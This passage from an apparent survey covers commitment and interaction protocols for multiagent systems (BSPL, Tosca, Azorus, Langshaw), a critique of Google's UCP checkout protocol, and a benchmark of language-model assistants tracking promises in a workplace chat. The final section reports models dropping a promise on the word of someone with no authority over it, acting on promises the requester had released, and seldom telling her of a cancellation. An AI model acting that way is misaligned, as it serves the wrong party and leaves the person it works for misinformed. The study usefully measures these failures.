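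An *information protocol* constrains each message by the data it needs and the data it produces. The main language for writing these protocols is BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), which Singh introduced in 2011. *Tosca* (King, Günay and colleagues, 2017) gives a short example with a merchant, a customer and a shipper.

| Message | Sender and recipient | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
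| Quote | Merchant to customer | Nothing | Order number, item, price |
| Payment | Customer to merchant | Order number | Payment number |
| Shipping request | Merchant to shipper | Order number | Request number |
| Shipment | Shipper to customer | Order number | Shipment number |

An agent may send a message if it already knows everything the message needs and does not yet know anything the message would produce. The customer can't pay before receiving a quote, because the quote supplies the order number. The merchant can ask for shipping before or after the customer pays. If the merchant wants payment first, the designer makes the shipping request require the payment number. In NetBill, the same change to the receipt would stop a merchant from sending the decryption key before the customer has paid.

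*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) uses the term *causality* for these rules about what a sender must or must not know. A second principle, *integrity*, forbids messages in the same run from containing conflicting information. The order number identifies the run, so a merchant cannot quote two different prices for order 17.

Integrity can also make two messages mutually exclusive. If a shipment and a refund both produce the order's final status, a seller that has sent one cannot send the other. This works because the same agent controls both messages. If the customer could set the status by cancelling and the seller could set it by shipping, they might do so at the same moment, so the protocol would not be *safe*. Software can detect this before anyone builds an agent. It can also check that a protocol is *live*, meaning that any run can continue until every item of data has a value.

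An agent can follow these rules using only its own messages, without knowing the overall state. The designer still decides how much freedom to allow. For example, a merchant cannot send a free trial under the protocol above, because only a quote produces an order number.

### Tosca

The four messages don't specify who owes what. King and colleagues specify that separately in Cupid, the database language for commitments with deadlines. As in the earlier Cupid example, a quote commits the merchant to ship within five time units of a prompt payment. The protocol, which determines what the agents can send, is separate from the commitments, which determine what they ought to send, so a designer can change either without rewriting the other.

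Each agent runs its Cupid queries on its own messages, so the agents can reach different answers. Tosca is a method for adding the messages needed to bring them back together. Its definition of alignment covers every stage of a commitment:

- If the creditor concludes that a commitment has begun, detached or been violated, the debtor must conclude the same.
- If the debtor concludes that it has discharged the commitment or that the commitment has expired, the creditor must conclude the same.

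Suppose the customer pays an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive. That payment detaches the merchant's commitment to ship, so the customer now expects a shipment that the merchant does not know it owes. Tosca compares the commitment with the protocol, finds that the merchant has no way to learn of the payment, and adds a message in which the customer tells the merchant about it.

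The escrow service is also committed to paying the merchant within five time units once the merchant has kept its promise. It sees neither the quote nor the shipment, so Tosca adds messages in which the merchant forwards the quote and the shipper reports the delivery. A designer can generate the extra messages for each commitment separately and then combine them, because the messages never produce conflicting data.

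King and colleagues prove that the enlarged protocol is safe if the original was safe, and live if the original was live. This holds because a forwarding message needs only data that the sender already has and produces only its own number. They also prove that the agents can reach an aligned state from any point in any run. Alignment is not guaranteed, however, because agents remain free not to forward anything, as the paper acknowledges. King and colleagues support these results with proof sketches and report no measurements of a running system.

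The definition of alignment allows one error that can harm the merchant. In the original four-message sale, the shipper delivers to the customer and the merchant does not observe the delivery. Under Cupid's rules, the merchant's query finds no shipment in the merchant's own records and reports a violation even when the delivery was on time. King and colleagues say instead that if the delivery is late, the customer can detect a violation and the merchant cannot. Because only the merchant, as debtor, holds the mistaken view, the agents still count as aligned, and Tosca's rules add no message to correct it. If the merchant has also promised a refund after any violation, its agent will conclude that it owes the customer money even though the delivery was on time. A designer can prevent this by having the shipper report the delivery to the merchant as well.

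Deadlines cause a further difficulty, because Tosca dates a message by when each agent learns of it. If an offer closes at midnight and the customer pays a minute before, the payment may arrive a minute after. The customer then concludes that the merchant owes the goods, while the merchant concludes that the offer has expired. King and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and suggest time limits at least ten times longer than the largest delay or clock difference. Longer limits make such cases rarer, but a payment sent just before the deadline can still arrive late. The protocol could use the time of sending instead, if the merchant is willing to trust the customer's clock.

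### Programming an agent on two layers

Azorus, the 2025 system that adds commitments to the agent language Jason, uses the same two layers. Jason is a belief-desire-intention language, in which an agent has beliefs and goals and runs a plan when one of them changes. The designer writes a protocol in BSPL and commitments in Cupid, and Azorus turns them into an adapter for each role. The adapter stores the agent's messages, lists the messages the agent may send now, and handles queries about the agent's commitments, so the programmer writes only the code for the agent's own choices.

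Chopra and colleagues demonstrate this with a sale between a buyer, a seller and a bank. The six messages are an offer, an acceptance, a payment instruction to the bank, a transfer from the bank to the seller, a shipment and a refund. The protocol allows 658 different complete runs, counting every possible order of sending and receiving. In one of them, the seller has the money and ships while the buyer's acceptance is still on its way. Writing out every run by hand would be impractical, and fixing one order would exclude the other 657.

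The seller's program needs a few short plans. If the bank has transferred the money on time and the item is in stock, the seller ships it. If the item is out of stock or the seller has missed the shipping deadline, the seller sends a refund.

Chopra and colleagues then remove each layer in turn to show what goes wrong:

- Without commitments, the programmer tells the seller to ship once the money has arrived. The seller then ships even if the money came too late and the offer has expired.
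- Without the protocol, the seller can react to one commitment by shipping and to another by sending a refund, so the buyer may get both.

These illustrations are convincing, but Chopra and colleagues offer no other evaluation. They do not measure speed or test whether programmers make fewer mistakes. They also point out that even a live protocol does not prevent a deadlock like the one between Buyer-A and Seller-A.

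Their example has an alignment problem of its own. The seller's commitment to the buyer detaches when the bank transfers the money, but the bank sends the transfer message only to the seller. The buyer therefore can't learn from its queries that the seller owes the goods or has failed to send them. The refund goes to the bank, so the buyer doesn't see that either. Chopra and colleagues mention that Azorus could be combined with methods that produce alignment, which the buyer needs in this sale.

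Other tools concentrate on the protocol. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) reports that Kiko, a programming model built on BSPL, guarantees that agents follow the protocol. For agents that do one thing at a time, the guarantee holds before they run. It does not cover commitments, so an agent can send only permitted messages and still break a commitment. The paper compares BSPL to assembly language because designers have to specify individual messages, and it describes Langshaw, a higher-level language that compiles to BSPL. It also says that researchers working on these tools have not yet explained how to build very large systems.

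### A standard for shopping agents

Companies are now writing protocols for agents that shop on a person's behalf. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), led by Google, covers the checkout between a customer's platform and a business. The platform can create, look up, update, complete or cancel a checkout, and the business answers each request.

Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, find that UCP relies on the unstated assumption that the platform waits for each answer before it sends the next request. Suppose the platform asks to change an order and immediately asks to complete the purchase. If the network delays the first request, the business may complete the old order. The customer then gets the wrong goods, even though both sides followed the published operations.

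Repeated requests can also cause problems. UCP requires a unique key in each request so that the business can ignore duplicates. Google's sample program makes a new key for every request, so the business can ignore a message that the network duplicated, but an agent that retries could buy the same thing twice.

Christie and colleagues rewrote the checkout in Langshaw, where each action names the earlier actions it depends on and each role has authority over particular data. A business can confirm a checkout only after the platform has created it, and only the business can set the total. They also built a platform agent that completed purchases with Google's reference server, through a proxy that translates between the two formats. The platform agent has 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample. The proxy adds 163 lines, so 260 is the fairer figure for a single connection. Other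 agents could reuse the proxy, however.

Data in Langshaw never changes once an agent has set it, so in the simplest version of the translation, a platform that wants to revise a checkout must cancel it and start again. An observer cannot tell whether the checkout was cancelled for a revision or because the customer gave up. The demonstration also runs through a server that holds a shared state for the platform and the proxy. Christie and colleagues leave to future work a version in which each agent keeps its own state.

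None of this specifies what the parties owe each other. The checkout fields that Christie and colleagues reproduce from UCP cover the items, price, buyer, payment, status and any resulting order, with links to documents such as the terms of service, but no field records a commitment. An agent would have to look elsewhere to find out whether completing a checkout obliges the business to deliver by a certain date or to refund a late order. The Langshaw version does not add this information.

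Christie and colleagues make a similar complaint about Agent2Agent (A2A), a widely used protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another. They say its rules are mostly written in prose, which leaves some points unclear, for example whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. In their view, both standards support meaning weakly, as the old FIPA standard did.

### Promises by language models

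Many of the agents such standards are meant for run on language models, so they can make promises in ordinary words without any protocol. Some designs make the promise explicit. *GenCoord* (2026) describes pairs of agents that work together on physical tasks, each with information the other lacks. In one version they discuss the work in natural language, with at most eight calls to the model. They use one marker to enclose the task list proposed for each agent and another to accept a particular proposal. In the other version they use a short formal language. Requiring acceptance is closer to Castelfranchi's account of commitment than to Singh's, and it suits partners who must divide a job.

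Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether models keep track of promises made in a shared workplace chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks an assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and the assistant agrees. Later, someone tells it not to bother. Under Singh's rules, only Alice or the organisation whose policies govern the promise can release the assistant. Wei and colleagues also allow anyone Alice has named to decide. A manager who outranks Alice cannot release the assistant on rank alone.

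The experiment ran 1,440 episodes with each of six models, varying who spoke, how they phrased it, how long the assistant had to wait and whether its instructions specified who may cancel. A quarter of the episodes were used to adjust the prompts, and the reported results cover the rest. The assistant fails if it drops a promise on the word of someone with no right to release it, or if it carries out a promise that Alice has released.

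Without instructions about cancelling, the small model Qwen3.5-9B still did what it had promised, such as booking a room, in 69% of runs after the creditor directly cancelled. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs when an ordinary colleague told it to, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. Forgetting explains part of Qwen3.8-27B's rate, since it also dropped 31% of the promises that nobody had cancelled. When the creditor cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead after all, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least 67% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

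A paragraph of instructions on who may cancel largely stopped the larger models from obeying the wrong person, but it did little to stop small models from acting on released promises. Giving the models a list showing who was owed each promise made that error more common in three of them. Gemma-4-12B's error rate rose from 53% to 74% because the list still showed the commitment as open after Alice had cancelled it. When the list also recorded the release, the rate fell to 32%.

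Wei and colleagues then let five of the models keep their own ledger, in which they recorded each promise and any change to it.

| Model | Carried out a released promise, no ledger | With ledger | Fully correct with instructions only | With instructions and ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 59% | 67% |
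| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% | 49% | 83% |

The middle columns show why a record and a rule are both necessary. With the ledger but no instructions, the models recorded a release by someone with no right to give one in 42% to 85% of the relevant runs, and then acted on that record. In the last two columns, which add the rule, only gpt-6-luna's improvement is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

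The ledger plays roughly the same role for a language model as the social state does in a commitment machine, and the instructions supply the rules for updating it. However, the chats were scripted and in English, and no messages crossed because the assistant took its turn after each step. The results also depend on how much the models reason before they answer. Most runs had reasoning turned off, and turning it on cut the rate at which Gemma carried out released promises from 53% to 9%.

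Chopra and Singh regard the disagreement behind acting on a released promise as harmless, because only the debtor believes in the commitment. Here it results in a room nobody wants or an order somebody has to send back. The models also produced misalignment in the strict sense. When a person Alice had named cancelled on her behalf, the models without instructions told her in at most 19% of runs. Unless she had read the message in the channel herself, she would still be counting on the room.
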